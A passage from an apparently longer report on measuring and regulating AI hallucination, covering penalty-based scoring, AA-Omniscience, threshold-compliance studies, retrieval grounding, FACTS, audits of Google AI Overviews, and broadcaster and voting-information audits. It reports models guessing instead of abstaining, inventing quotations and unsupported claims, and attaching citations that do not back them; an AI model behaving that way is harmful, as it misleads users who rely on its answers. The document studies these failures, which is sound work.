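This is above zero when p is greater than L/(1 + L). A tester who wants answering to pay only above a confidence t can set L/(1 + L) equal to t, which gives

L = t/(1 − t)

The table shows the penalties for three thresholds and the average score from answering at three levels of confidence.

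| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | 60% sure | 80% sure | 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

A model that is 80% sure should therefore answer at the first two thresholds and abstain at the third. (The 2025 version of the paper misprints the middle penalty as 2.) An equivalent scheme gives 1 point for a right answer, t points for abstaining and none for a wrong answer.

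The American SAT used to penalize wrong answers, as have several Indian entrance examinations. Kalai and colleagues also want each question to state the rule, so that the model can adjust to it. They want the rule in mainstream tests because companies can ignore a separate hallucination test. The right threshold depends on the use. A made-up expansion of an acronym is a nuisance, but a made-up weight limit for a lift could kill someone. Stating a threshold lets a tester grade consistently without first deciding how serious every possible error is.

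Kalai and colleagues tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using the SimpleQA questions. They also tested a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. The safeguard reduced errors, but under ordinary grading it also lowered every model's accuracy, in Gemini's case from 71% to 61%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore have rejected it. With the rule stated and a penalty of 1, the safeguard raised every model's score, in Gemini's case from 0.46 to 0.55.

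All four models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. Without the safeguard, each scored below zero at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, which is worse than a program that replied "I don't know" to every question.

### AA-Omniscience and its three measures

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025 with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). Software built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from official documentation and other recognised sources, then revised or discarded those that were too easy or ambiguous, and people reviewed the results. For example, the software changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to ask for a Privy Council case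 decided in 2020, because many cases fit the first version. It discarded a question about when a page of Python documentation was last edited, because that tests knowledge of a web page rather than of Python.

The models answer without search tools or documents. Their instructions say that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but do not state a penalty. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash in the original test, compares each answer with the answer key and marks it correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in millions of British thermal units per ton and to one decimal place. The key's answer is 24.8, so "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect.

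If c, p, i and a are the numbers of answers in these four groups, the three measures are

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The index subtracts one point for each wrong answer, so it corresponds to a threshold of 0.5. It runs from −100 to 100, and a model that never answers scores 0.

The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it leaves out the questions that the model got right. Suppose a model has 62.6% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 51.3%. It failed to answer 37.4% of the questions correctly, and 51.3% of those failures were wrong answers. It was therefore wrong on 0.513 × 37.4, or about 19%, of all questions, so a newspaper that reported "AI hallucinates half the time" would overstate the model's error rate by a factor of more than two. The model's index is 62.6 − 19.2, or about 43.

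In November 2025 the best index was 4.8, for Claude 4.1 Opus, and only three of 36 models scored above zero. The newest scores come from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which Artificial Analysis introduced in October 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 leads at its highest setting, with an index of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. Version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the gap between 4.8 and 67 if anything understates the progress. Figures marked "about" in the table are calculated from the published ones.

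| Model and test version | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, original | 16% | 26% | about 22% | about −6 |
| GPT-5 (high), original | 39% | 81% | about 49% | about −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus, original | 36% | 48% | about 31% | 4.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max), v1.1 | 79% | about 57% | about 12% | 67 |

GPT-5 knew more than twice as much as Claude 4.5 Haiku but had a lower index because it guessed so often. In the last row, Fable 5.2 is wrong far less often than Claude 4.1 Opus was, but when it lacks the right answer it seems to guess at least as readily. (The published scores are rounded, so its hallucination rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.) Most of the improvement appears to come from knowing more rather than guessing less, though the comparison is rough because the two versions contain different questions.

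Google's Gemini 4 has the opposite profile. Two of its versions, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each, so they answered at most about 4% of all questions wrong. Neither is among the top three on the index, where the third-highest score is 64, so neither can have answered much more than 65% correctly. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest hallucination rate, at 8%. Small models usually know less, so a low rate alone doesn't show that a model is useful. No GPT-6 model is in the top three on any measure.

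The choice of penalty could reverse this ranking. With nine points off for each wrong answer, Fable 5.2 would score about 79 − 9 × 12 = −29. A model with Gemini 4's hallucination rate that got only half the questions right would get 2% wrong and score 50 − 9 × 2 = 32. Fable 5.2 might have abstained more if its instructions had mentioned a nine-point penalty, but only if it follows such instructions.

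### Whether models follow a stated threshold

Experiments from 2026 suggest that many models do this poorly. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of four small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) on short factual questions. The prompt stated the scoring rule in Kalai and colleagues' words. At a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", they abstained on 91%.

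The threshold had little to do with that apparent caution. With the added line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than one percentage point. Without the line, the models abstained slightly less at the higher threshold. Some models also declined a question at a low threshold but answered it at a higher one, which is inconsistent unless their confidence changed. In the worst case, such reversals affected 40% of a model's questions. Other changes of wording had more effect than the threshold. Asking for a reply of only a few words cut abstention to 9%, while giving permission to say "I don't know", with no threshold, raised it to 55%.

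A model might fail because it cannot estimate its own chance of being right. Moon tested this by supplying the probability. The prompt included a candidate answer, its chance of being correct (for example, 70%) and the rule, then asked whether to give the answer. On a measure where strictly following the rule scores 1 and completely ignoring it scores 0, the small models averaged 0.037. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did much better, but the threshold still barely affected how often they withheld their own answers.

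Moon's models had at most 32 billion parameters, and the results may not carry over to the strongest current ones. The four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested at least moved in the right direction. Other studies that Moon reviews had mixed results. Kumaran and colleagues found in a 2026 study that large models abstained more as the threshold rose but did not follow it closely. GPT-4o, for example, declined 47% of questions even when it needed to be only 10% sure to answer. Another study, RiskEval, found that abstention barely changed as the stated penalty increased.

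A provider could have a separate system decide whether to release a model's answers. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared two approaches on Qwen3-14B. The first used reinforcement learning to teach the model when to abstain, and brought no consistent gain. The second left the model unchanged and trained a separate selector to estimate whether each answer was correct, releasing only those that scored above a threshold. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, the selector released answers to 30.9% of questions, compared with 20.2% for a simpler confidence filter, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong, compared with 23.0%. But on a second set of questions, which the selector had not trained on, it scored below a system that always abstains. Moon's external filter also worked on familiar kinds of question, but on others it could do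 worse than abstaining every time.

There is some evidence that models contain information about whether a question can be answered. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten open models on questions that had no definite answer or lacked the information needed for one. The models' internal activity distinguished these from answerable questions well above chance, yet on average the models still leaned towards answering 27% of them. The parts of the network that favoured answering tended to act early, while the parts that favoured abstaining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the outcome. A small program that read these internal signals chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12 percentage points more often than the models did. This suggests that some guesses are avoidable, but it is only partial evidence about ordinary hallucination,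 because an unanswerable question is not quite the same as one whose answer the model never learned.

### What a regulator could fix as a pass mark

An accuracy requirement would reward guessing, and a model could meet a limit on the hallucination rate by refusing to answer. Calibration does not work as a pass mark either. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a model that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but a user who ignores the reported confidence gets only false answers.

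The confidence rule offers something better. A model's score is above zero when c is greater than i × t/(1 − t), and this rearranges to

c / (c + i) > t

So a regulator can state the pass mark without mentioning penalties, by requiring that more than a share t of the model's answers be right. For t = 0.9, more than nine answers in ten must be right. The rule also needs to specify how to count partial answers, which AA-Omniscience scores as zero. The regulator would also need to set a minimum share of questions answered, since a model could otherwise pass by answering one easy question.

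By this standard, Claude Fable 5.2 gets about 79 answers right for every 12 wrong, so about 87% of its answers are right. It would pass at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.75 but fail at 0.9. The model with 62.6% accuracy would be right on about 77% of its answers and would narrowly pass at 0.75.

The right value of t depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. That is a value judgement, which no test can settle, and it varies by field. A higher threshold makes sense for drug doses than for pub quizzes. Marking each field separately would also prevent a model's strong results in software from offsetting weak results in law. In the first AA-Omniscience results, models from three companies led in different fields.

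A fixed passing score is only meaningful for a fixed set of questions. The same model would pass easily on capital cities and fail on obscure case law, and when Artificial Analysis removed the easy questions, most of the same models scored lower. But if the questions stay fixed, developers can train on them, so Artificial Analysis has published only a tenth of its questions. When it introduced version 1.1, the scores of 86 models on the public and private questions differed by 0.2 points on average, which gave no sign of widespread training on the public questions. A regulator could keep its own questions secret, replace them regularly, and test the same reference models on each new set to see whether it was harder.

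The provider would then need a way to challenge the answer key. Jackson and colleagues reproduce grading instructions that include a question about which version of NumPy, a software library, introduced a certain feature. The listed answer is "1.5.0", and the grader must mark "1.5" as incorrect. Such a decision hardly matters on a leaderboard, but a company facing a fine would appeal. Jackson and colleagues also acknowledge that questions written by GPT-5 might favour models from the same family. An official test would need an independent reviewer for disputed questions, and the reviewer's corrections would have to apply to every model's score.

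Certification would also have to cover the product's settings and hidden instructions. Fable 5.2 scores 67, 65 or 64 depending on how much computation the user pays for, and Moon's results show that adding one line to a prompt can greatly change how often a model abstains.

For individual answers, asking the model the same question twice may be a more useful safeguard than a pass mark. It is directly relevant to negligence as Evans and colleagues define it, because a provider whose model gives three different birthdays in three attempts can hardly argue that nobody could have detected the problem. The check adds to the cost of every answer and, as Terven and colleagues note, misses errors that the model repeats every time. But it gives an adjudicator a specific precaution to ask about.

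### What a closed-book test leaves out

AA-Omniscience measures what a model can recall, although many assistants can search the web. Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), argues that recall still matters because a model needs it to choose the right search. If a user asks about an "MCP" (Model Context Protocol), a model that expands the acronym as "Multi Client Persistence" will look up the wrong thing. Models that can search also still have an incentive to guess, because right-or-wrong grading favors a guess over "I don't know" whenever the search fails.

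A closed-book score is a poor estimate of how often an assistant with search is wrong, because retrieval can both supply missing facts and introduce new errors. The FACTS tests address part of this problem by checking answers against supplied documents, and audits of real products examine the answers users receive. Closed-book tests are particularly weak on facts that change, such as Medicaid limits. Fewer than 2% of the original AA-Omniscience questions concerned information that first became available in 2025.

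The questions are also all in English, many of the sources are from the United States, Britain and other English-speaking countries, and all the answers are short and exact. A model that is careful with single dates can still be careless in a long biography. The test doesn't give credit for partial knowledge either. "Sometime in autumn" would be a helpful and truthful reply to the question about Kalai's birthday, but the scoring rule has categories only for right answers, wrong answers and not answering.

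## Grounding answers in documents

A model that can look things up gets far more questions right. Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, put 1,000 short factual questions to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with and without a collection of documents to search. It answered 28.6% correctly from memory and 94.8% with the documents. The collection held one web page gathered for each question, so this is close to a best case. ("RAG" stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the industry's name for the method.)

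Retrieval also makes it possible to judge an answer by whether the cited documents support it, as well as by whether it is true. An inspector who cannot tell whether the answer is true can often still check this support by reading the documents.

### From a question to a cited answer

The most widely used system of this kind is Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above ordinary search results. Google does not publish the full design, but *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) describes a customised Gemini model that works alongside Google's ranking software and its database of facts about people, places and things. Most such systems follow roughly the same six steps, and each step can introduce its own kind of error.

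The system first turns the user's question into one or more search queries. If it gets the subject wrong here, as with the misread acronym "MCP", every later step works on the wrong material.

It then searches, using a search engine's index for the web. For a company's own files, software usually cuts the documents into passages and turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then retrieves the passages whose numbers are closest to the query's. The search may find no good source. One AI Overview said Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987, but the museum opened on 11 May 1986, as Jamaica's *Daily Gleaner* reported the next day. The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, describes the three pages the overview linked to: a Facebook page where Marley's daughter had posted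 photographs but no opening date, a travel blog with inexact information, and a Wikipedia article that gave both 1986 and 1987.

Next the system ranks what it has found and keeps a few documents, which may be the wrong ones. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) examined AI Overviews collected in September 2026 for almost 3,500 health questions. The overviews cited only 44.4% of the top five ordinary search results for the same questions. They relied more on commercial publishers such as WebMD and Healthline, and less on academic health systems and government services. The cited pages also scored slightly lower on several measures of credibility, such as whether a page named a qualified author. Xu and colleagues found the opposite for trending searches. The sites that overviews cited had a mean credibility rating of 0.73 out of 1, against 0.61 for the other first-page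 results. Xu and colleagues rated whole websites, while Agnoli and colleagues rated individual pages, so the two results can both be right.

Documents are often too long to use in full, so the system selects passages. A passage can come from the right page and still answer a different question. One overview gave 10:30 p.m. as the expected end of the 2026 Oscars, but the only cited page with that time was about the 2025 ceremony.

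The model then writes the answer, and it can misread a passage or add something that no passage contains. An overview about the cellist Yo-Yo Ma said there was no record of his induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, but it linked to the Hall's list of members, which includes him. Another overview described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, but its source said the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. When a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, the overview included an instruction to keep the child awake, which was not in any of the cited pages.

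Finally, the system attaches citations, but a link may not support its sentence, or a sentence may have no link. Agnoli and colleagues found that 20.8% of the statements in their overviews were factual claims without a citation. Overviews with no citations at all were more common for the high-risk questions (17.6%) than for the low-risk ones (6.4%).

An outsider usually sees only the finished answer, so cannot tell which step failed. A man in Toronto asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died, and the overview reported no credible evidence that he had. A *Daily Mail* headline about his death appeared directly below it. The article may never have reached the model, or the model may have received it and not used it.

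Do Rosario and colleagues had partial records for two of the products they tested, and almost every wrong answer in those records came with retrieved material. So the typical failure was to retrieve a document that did not settle the question and answer anyway. In pilot runs on one product, the retrieved text contained the right answer in a third of the failures.

### Testing an answer claim by claim

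The usual way to check a long answer dates from 2023, when Sewon Min and colleagues introduced FActScore. It splits a generated biography into atomic claims, checks each one against Wikipedia and reports the share that is supported. In 2024 Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced SAFE, which uses live searches instead of Wikipedia. A language model splits the answer, rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, searches Google and decides whether the results support the claim. Both methods use outside evidence, so they estimate whether an answer is true. A grounding check splits the answer in the same way but accepts as evidence only the documents that the answer cites.

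Xu and colleagues sort claims into five groups. A claim is clear if a cited page directly supports it, and vague if the support is only general or implied. It is ambiguous if the cited pages conflict, incorrect if a page contradicts it, and omitted if no page addresses it. Clear and vague claims count as supported.

Suppose someone asks an assistant about the Marley museum and gets this answer, which makes five claims and links to two invented pages: "The Bob Marley Museum, in Kingston, Jamaica, was once the singer's home. It opened in 1987, on an anniversary of Marley's death, and the *Daily Gleaner* reported the opening."

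| Claim | What the cited pages contain | Label | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The museum is in Kingston | The first page gives a Kingston address | Clear | Yes |
| It was once Marley's home | The first page describes a tour of Marley's old bedroom | Vague | Yes |
| It opened in 1987 | The second page gives 1986 in one place and 1987 in another | Ambiguous | No |
| It opened on an anniversary of Marley's death | The first page has it opening on Marley's birthday | Incorrect | Yes |
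| The *Daily Gleaner* reported the opening | Neither page mentions the newspaper | Omitted | Yes |

The documents support two of the five claims, although four are true. If the second page had given 1987 in both places, the third claim would have counted as supported and the grounding score would have risen from 40% to 60%, even though the date would still have been wrong.

In large studies, software splits the text into claims and checks them, but it makes mistakes. Xu and colleagues had two people review the claims that their software had extracted from 100 overviews. Only 24 of 1,379 claims were faulty, but the software had missed 273 facts, about one in six. The reviewers also examined 100 of its verdicts on whether a claim was supported and agreed with 98.

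A study can report the share of claims that are supported or the share of answers in which every claim is supported. The second can be much lower, because a long answer contains many claims that could be unsupported. Xu and colleagues checked about 13 claims per overview and found that 89% were supported. If the unsupported claims were scattered at random, only about 22% of overviews would have none. The real share is probably higher, since errors tend to cluster in bad answers.

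### The FACTS leaderboard

FACTS is a set of four tests from Google that covers grounding alongside other kinds of accuracy. Google DeepMind (2025) released 3,513 of the examples, and Kaggle, a Google-owned platform for data science, keeps the rest private and runs the leaderboard. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, describe the parts:

- **Grounding** gives the model a document of up to 32,000 tokens and asks for a long answer based only on that document.
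- **Search** asks 1,884 questions that are hard to answer without looking things up, and gives every model the same search tool. One asks for the earliest film written by the creator of *The Sopranos*.
- **Parametric** asks 2,104 questions that the model must answer from memory. All the answers appear in Wikipedia.
- **Multimodal** asks about 1,500 questions about images.

Other language models grade the responses. On Search and Parametric, a Gemini model compares each response with a listed answer. On Multimodal, a response must include the essential facts from a human-written list and must not contradict anything on it. One response correctly identified a Mexican locomotive but failed because it gave the wrong year for the locomotive's introduction.

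On Grounding, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 each fail a response if it contains any claim the document does not support. The score is the average of their results. A model could otherwise pass by writing something too vague to be wrong, so the graders also fail responses that do not properly address the request, such as a summary of wind power's pros and cons that lists few of either.

Cheng and colleagues compared the two graders with people on 320 responses. Their published rates imply that people judged 68 of the responses ungrounded. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 75 responses, including 33 of those 68, and GPT-5 flagged 115, including 46 of them. People had accepted most of the responses that each grader flagged. A grader that passed everything would have agreed with people 79% of the time, compared with 76% for Gemini and 72% for GPT-5, but it would have caught no ungrounded responses. The researchers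 chose their graders on a measure that gives grounded and ungrounded responses equal weight. On Multimodal, the grader found 78% of the contradictions that people had found, and people agreed with 63% of those it flagged.

People also overlook errors, so the graders may have been right in some of these disagreements. An average over many responses can still help rank models if the graders treat all the models alike. But it would be unfair for a regulator to penalise a provider for a single answer because one of these graders had flagged it.

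The table gives some of the December 2025 results, as percentages.

| Model | Grounding | Search | Parametric | Multimodal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 83.8 | 76.4 | 46.1 | 68.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.9 | 63.2 | 46.9 | 62.1 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 77.7 | 55.8 | 44.1 | 61.8 |
| Grok 4 | 54.7 | 75.3 | 58.6 | 25.7 | 53.6 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 | 73.2 | 30.6 | 39.2 | 51.3 |

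Claude 4.5 Opus came close to the leaders on Search despite scoring poorly from memory, so a closed-book test would have badly underrated it as a search assistant. Newer models did not always stick to a document better than older ones. Gemini 3 Pro beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by 20 points on Search and 13 on Parametric but scored 5 points lower on Grounding. GPT-5.1 scored 50.0 on Grounding, almost 20 points below GPT-5.

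In March 2026 Gemini 2.5 Pro still had the highest score of 21 models on the Multimodal test, at 46.9%, according to The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter that tracks benchmarks.

Scores from different years are hard to compare because the graders have changed. The best model scored 83.6% when Google DeepMind (2024) launched the first version of the Grounding test, and 74.2% in December 2025. The documents and requests are the same, but one of the original three graders, Gemini 1.5 Pro, detected only 10 of the 68 ungrounded responses in the later comparison. Stricter grading probably explains much of the fall. A law that set a pass mark for grounding would therefore have to specify the grader as well as the test.

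Conversations are harder than single requests because an early mistake can affect later answers. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models in conversations that started from 950 questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. It required a citation for each factual statement, and its software read the cited sources in full. The best model tested, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, still hallucinated about 30% of the time.

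### Questions the documents cannot answer

The documents in FACTS Grounding always contain what the model needs, but real collections have gaps. A system meant to answer from a company's files should decline when the answer isn't in them. Do Rosario and colleagues tested this almost by accident. They had loaded the same 1,000 web pages into three commercial products, from OpenAI, Google and their own employer, CustomGPT.ai. When they checked the pages, they found that 18 did not contain the answer to the question paired with them. They kept these 18 questions in the test and asked each one three times, which gave 54 trials per product.

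Google's product answered in 53 of the trials, OpenAI's in 12 and CustomGPT.ai's in 9. Of Google's 53 answers, 33 were correct, presumably because the underlying Gemini model had learned the facts in training. Those correct answers would satisfy someone who only wants the fact, but not a hospital that wants doctors to follow its own protocols, because the answers would appear to come from those protocols.

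Overall accuracy does not reveal the problem. Google's product came first, with 96.8% of all 1,000 questions right, largely because it almost never declined to answer. Do Rosario and colleagues preferred a penalty score, which subtracts four points for each wrong answer and for any answer, right or wrong, to one of the 18 questions. On that score OpenAI's product came first with 0.86, ahead of Google's with 0.79 and CustomGPT.ai's with 0.77. Penalizing correct answers is debatable, but the order would have been the same if those answers had earned the usual point, with scores of about 0.87, 0.85 and 0.78.

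The researchers' employer had an interest in the result, but its product finished last on the main score, and the researchers published their records. Eighteen questions are too few to tell whether OpenAI's product or CustomGPT.ai's did better, but the gap between Google's product and the other two is much too large to be due to chance. Instructions don't explain that gap either, because the researchers told Google's and OpenAI's products to decline when the documents lacked an answer, and that instruction never reached CustomGPT.ai's.

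The products seem to follow different policies when a search finds little. Apart from the 18 questions, CustomGPT.ai's product declined to answer 289 times, and in 258 of those cases it returned no sources. This caution left questions unanswered even though the collection contained the answers. Google's product answered regardless of what the search returned. Do Rosario and colleagues expect such a policy to produce more invented answers on private files, about which a model has learned nothing in training, but they did not test this.

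A customer can also weaken grounding without meaning to. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, tested a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, on 30 tasks that required it to cite its sources and keep to them. The model passed 26 tasks with the original prompt, but only 9 after Commey added general-purpose rules to it.

### How accurate are AI Overviews?

In April 2026 the New York Times reported that about 91% of AI Overviews were correct, but that more than half of the correct ones had links that did not fully support them. Oumi, an AI start-up, did the analysis at the newspaper's request.

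Oumi ran the SimpleQA questions as Google searches in October 2025 and again in February 2026. Google moved AI Overviews from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3 between the two runs. Oumi's software took a screenshot of each overview, converted it to text and downloaded the linked passages. GPT-5 then compared the overview with the answer key, and HallOumi++, a model Oumi built for the purpose, checked whether the passages supported each claim.

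The share of correct overviews rose from 85% to 91%, but the share of correct overviews with some unsupported content also rose, from 37% to 56%. In the February run, only 39% of all overviews were both correct and fully supported, and the passages supported 67% of claims. Oumi judged correctness only on the question asked but judged support on everything in the overview, so an overview could be correct and still contain unsupported claims. If someone had asked where the Marley museum is, the five-claim answer above would have counted as correct but not fully supported.

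The rise in unsupported content fits the FACTS results, where Gemini 3 Pro also showed more factual knowledge than its predecessor but kept less closely to the documents it was given.

A Google spokesperson, Ned Adriance, told the New York Times that the study had "serious holes". Google objected that SimpleQA, which OpenAI built, contains wrong answers and does not reflect what people search for. According to Oumi, Google prefers SimpleQA Verified, a fact-checked set with about a quarter of the questions. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on the two sets differ by no more than about three percentage points.

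The objection about wrong answers could therefore move the 91% by a few points. It hardly affects the figures on support, because checking a claim against a linked page does not involve the answer key. The objection about realistic searches is stronger. SimpleQA's questions are deliberately difficult, so the 9% error rate on them is not the rate for everyday searches. The Star nevertheless reports an estimate that Google provides tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. This applies the 9% to all of Google's 5 trillion searches a year, as if each one produced an overview. Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending American searches in March and April 2026 and got an overview for only 13.7% of them. At that rate the estimate falls to about 7 million an hour, and it still assumes that ordinary searches are as hard as SimpleQA's questions.

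Oumi's support figures have a different weakness, which is that the software checked only the passage each link pointed to. Oumi acknowledges that Gemini may have used other parts of the page, so a claim supported only by the next paragraph would have counted as unsupported. Oumi also checked HallOumi++ by hand on only a small sample, including 25 accurate overviews. The company sells a platform for building such models.

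Two later studies of AI Overviews used other questions and other rules for what counts as evidence.

| Study | Questions | Evidence | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches | Full text of every page the overview cites | 89% |
| Oumi | Difficult short facts | Passages that the links point to | 67% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Health questions, often long | Pages cited for that particular statement | About 57% |

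The last figure is an estimate. Agnoli and colleagues used an earlier HallOumi model, which rated 47.1% of cited statements as supported. They then checked 100 statements themselves and found the model too strict. Correcting for this raised the figure to 56.7%, with an error range of 45% to 69%. The figure excludes statements with no citation.

Stricter rules about evidence gave lower results, although the questions also got harder. Nobody has applied all three rules to the same overviews, so it is unclear how much each difference matters. A reader who wants to verify a sentence will click the link beside it, so Agnoli and colleagues' rule is the closest to what readers expect of a citation. Xu and colleagues' rule is more lenient, because a claim can pass on the basis of a page cited for a different sentence. Even under that rule, about one claim in nine lacked adequate support.

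### What a citation guarantees

A reader can check a grounded answer against its source page and tell whether the provider's system misread the page or the page itself is wrong. This helps assign responsibility, because a provider has considerable control over whether its system reports a page faithfully. It has much less control over what the page contains, although it does choose which pages to use. In practice, however, Agnoli and colleagues note that people who get an AI Overview rarely compare it with its sources. A citation may even do harm if it makes an unsupported sentence look reliable.

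The health study suggests that how well an answer is grounded can be almost unrelated to whether it is right. Agnoli and colleagues graded the overviews against criteria physicians had written for each question, and the overviews earned 54% of the available points for accuracy. The correlation between an overview's support rate and its accuracy was 0.01, and overviews with no citations scored about as well as the rest. For 2,065 questions, physicians had named a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid, and 22% of the overviews made one.

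There are several possible reasons. The cited pages may be out of date. Gemini may answer mainly from what it learned in training, or the system may write the answer first and look for links afterwards. Both scores also came from automated graders, and errors in either would hide a real connection. Finally, 89% of the lost accuracy points were for leaving something out, and checking the sentences in an answer can't detect what is missing from it.

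A grounding rule would still be easier to enforce than a rule about truth. It could require providers to attach a passage to every factual sentence, check that the passage supports the sentence before showing the answer, and delete sentences that fail. Such a rule would have caught the advice to keep the child awake. But it would have allowed the museum's false opening date if Wikipedia had given only 1987, and it would not protect against a page written to mislead the system.

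## Outside audits on news and voting information

A grounding check can establish that an answer matches the page it links to, but not that the page is right. That requires comparing the answer with a more reliable record. Some organisations already keep such records for their own purposes. Broadcasters archive and correct their reports, election offices publish registration deadlines, and governments publish guidance on their own rules. Three recent audits graded AI answers against records of this kind. Unlike the answer key of a laboratory benchmark, these records existed before anyone tested chatbots, and people already had ways to dispute them.

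### How broadcasters marked the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran the study *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) with the BBC, which had earlier done a smaller one alone. In late May and early June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Each broadcaster asked the assistants the same 30 questions. The organisers chose these from real audience questions, such as "Is Türkiye in the EU?" and "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" Each question began with a request to use that broadcaster's own sources where possible.

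Journalists at the broadcasters then judged whether the facts and any direct quotations in each answer were accurate, whether the cited sources supported the claims, and whether the answer kept opinion apart from fact. They also checked whether the assistant had added opinions to a broadcaster's reporting and whether the answer gave a non-expert enough context. They rated each point as no issues, some issues, significant issues or "don't know".

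Of 2,709 answers, 45% had at least one significant issue, and 81% had at least one issue when lesser ones were counted. The headline figure therefore depends heavily on where a grader draws the line between "some" and "significant" issues.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
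| All four | 45% | 31% |

The assistants were about equally accurate, with significant errors in 18% to 22% of each one's answers, so Gemini came last because of its sourcing. Many of the errors were out-of-date facts. In late May 2025, more than a month after Pope Francis died, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each told at least one broadcaster that he was still Pope. Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer. The assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, a total that includes extra questions the broadcasters added on local matters.

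Journalists can do this sort of marking because they make the same judgements about each other's copy every day. ChatGPT told the BBC that Merseyside Police had reopened a murder investigation after a court cleared Peter Sullivan, who had spent more than 38 years in prison. According to the BBC article it cited, the new investigation began while the appeal was still under way. The BBC's marker called the answer unfair to the police and wrote that it "would lead to an editorial complaint". A marker unsure how serious an error is can ask what the newsroom would do if one of its own reporters had made it.

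Quotations are even easier to check, since the words are either in the source or not. Of 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with those quotations. When asked about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity attributed a statement to the city council that was not in the cited article and that the BBC could not find anywhere else.

Other verdicts depend more on who is marking. The Spanish broadcaster RTVE faulted ChatGPT for writing that the French politician Jordan Bardella lacked "experience" when the source suggested a lack of "preparation". RTVE thought the difference very relevant, but another editor might have accepted the wording. A larger disagreement between markers may also affect the averages. The BBC found significant issues in about half of the Gemini answers it marked, compared with 76% across all the broadcasters. Perhaps Gemini does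 worse outside English, or perhaps other newsrooms mark more strictly. The averages don't show which explanation is right, but the auditors could find out by having two broadcasters mark the same answers.

In a rough comparison of the BBC's own results, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% six months later. The share with a significant accuracy issue fell less, from 31% to 25%, and that drop could be chance, since the first round had 362 answers and the second had 237. The BBC had also switched three of the products from business or paid versions to free ones, which may have hidden some of the improvement.

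These percentages are for products from mid-2025, when ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on 2.5 Flash. The EBU (2025) wrote in its press release that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

### Testing chatbots on voting rules

Voter registration deadlines seem well suited to an audit because state law sets them, an election office publishes them, and checking a date takes no editorial judgement. Markers still have to be careful, because a state can set different deadlines for registering online, by post and in person. The right answer therefore depends on the exact case, as it does with the Medicaid limits that Feng studied.

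Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good hired Dewey Digital, part of the consultancy Dewey Square Group, to put voters' questions to seven products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, and Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode. The questions came word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions and concerned 63 close races. By late October the researchers had collected 151,872 answers.

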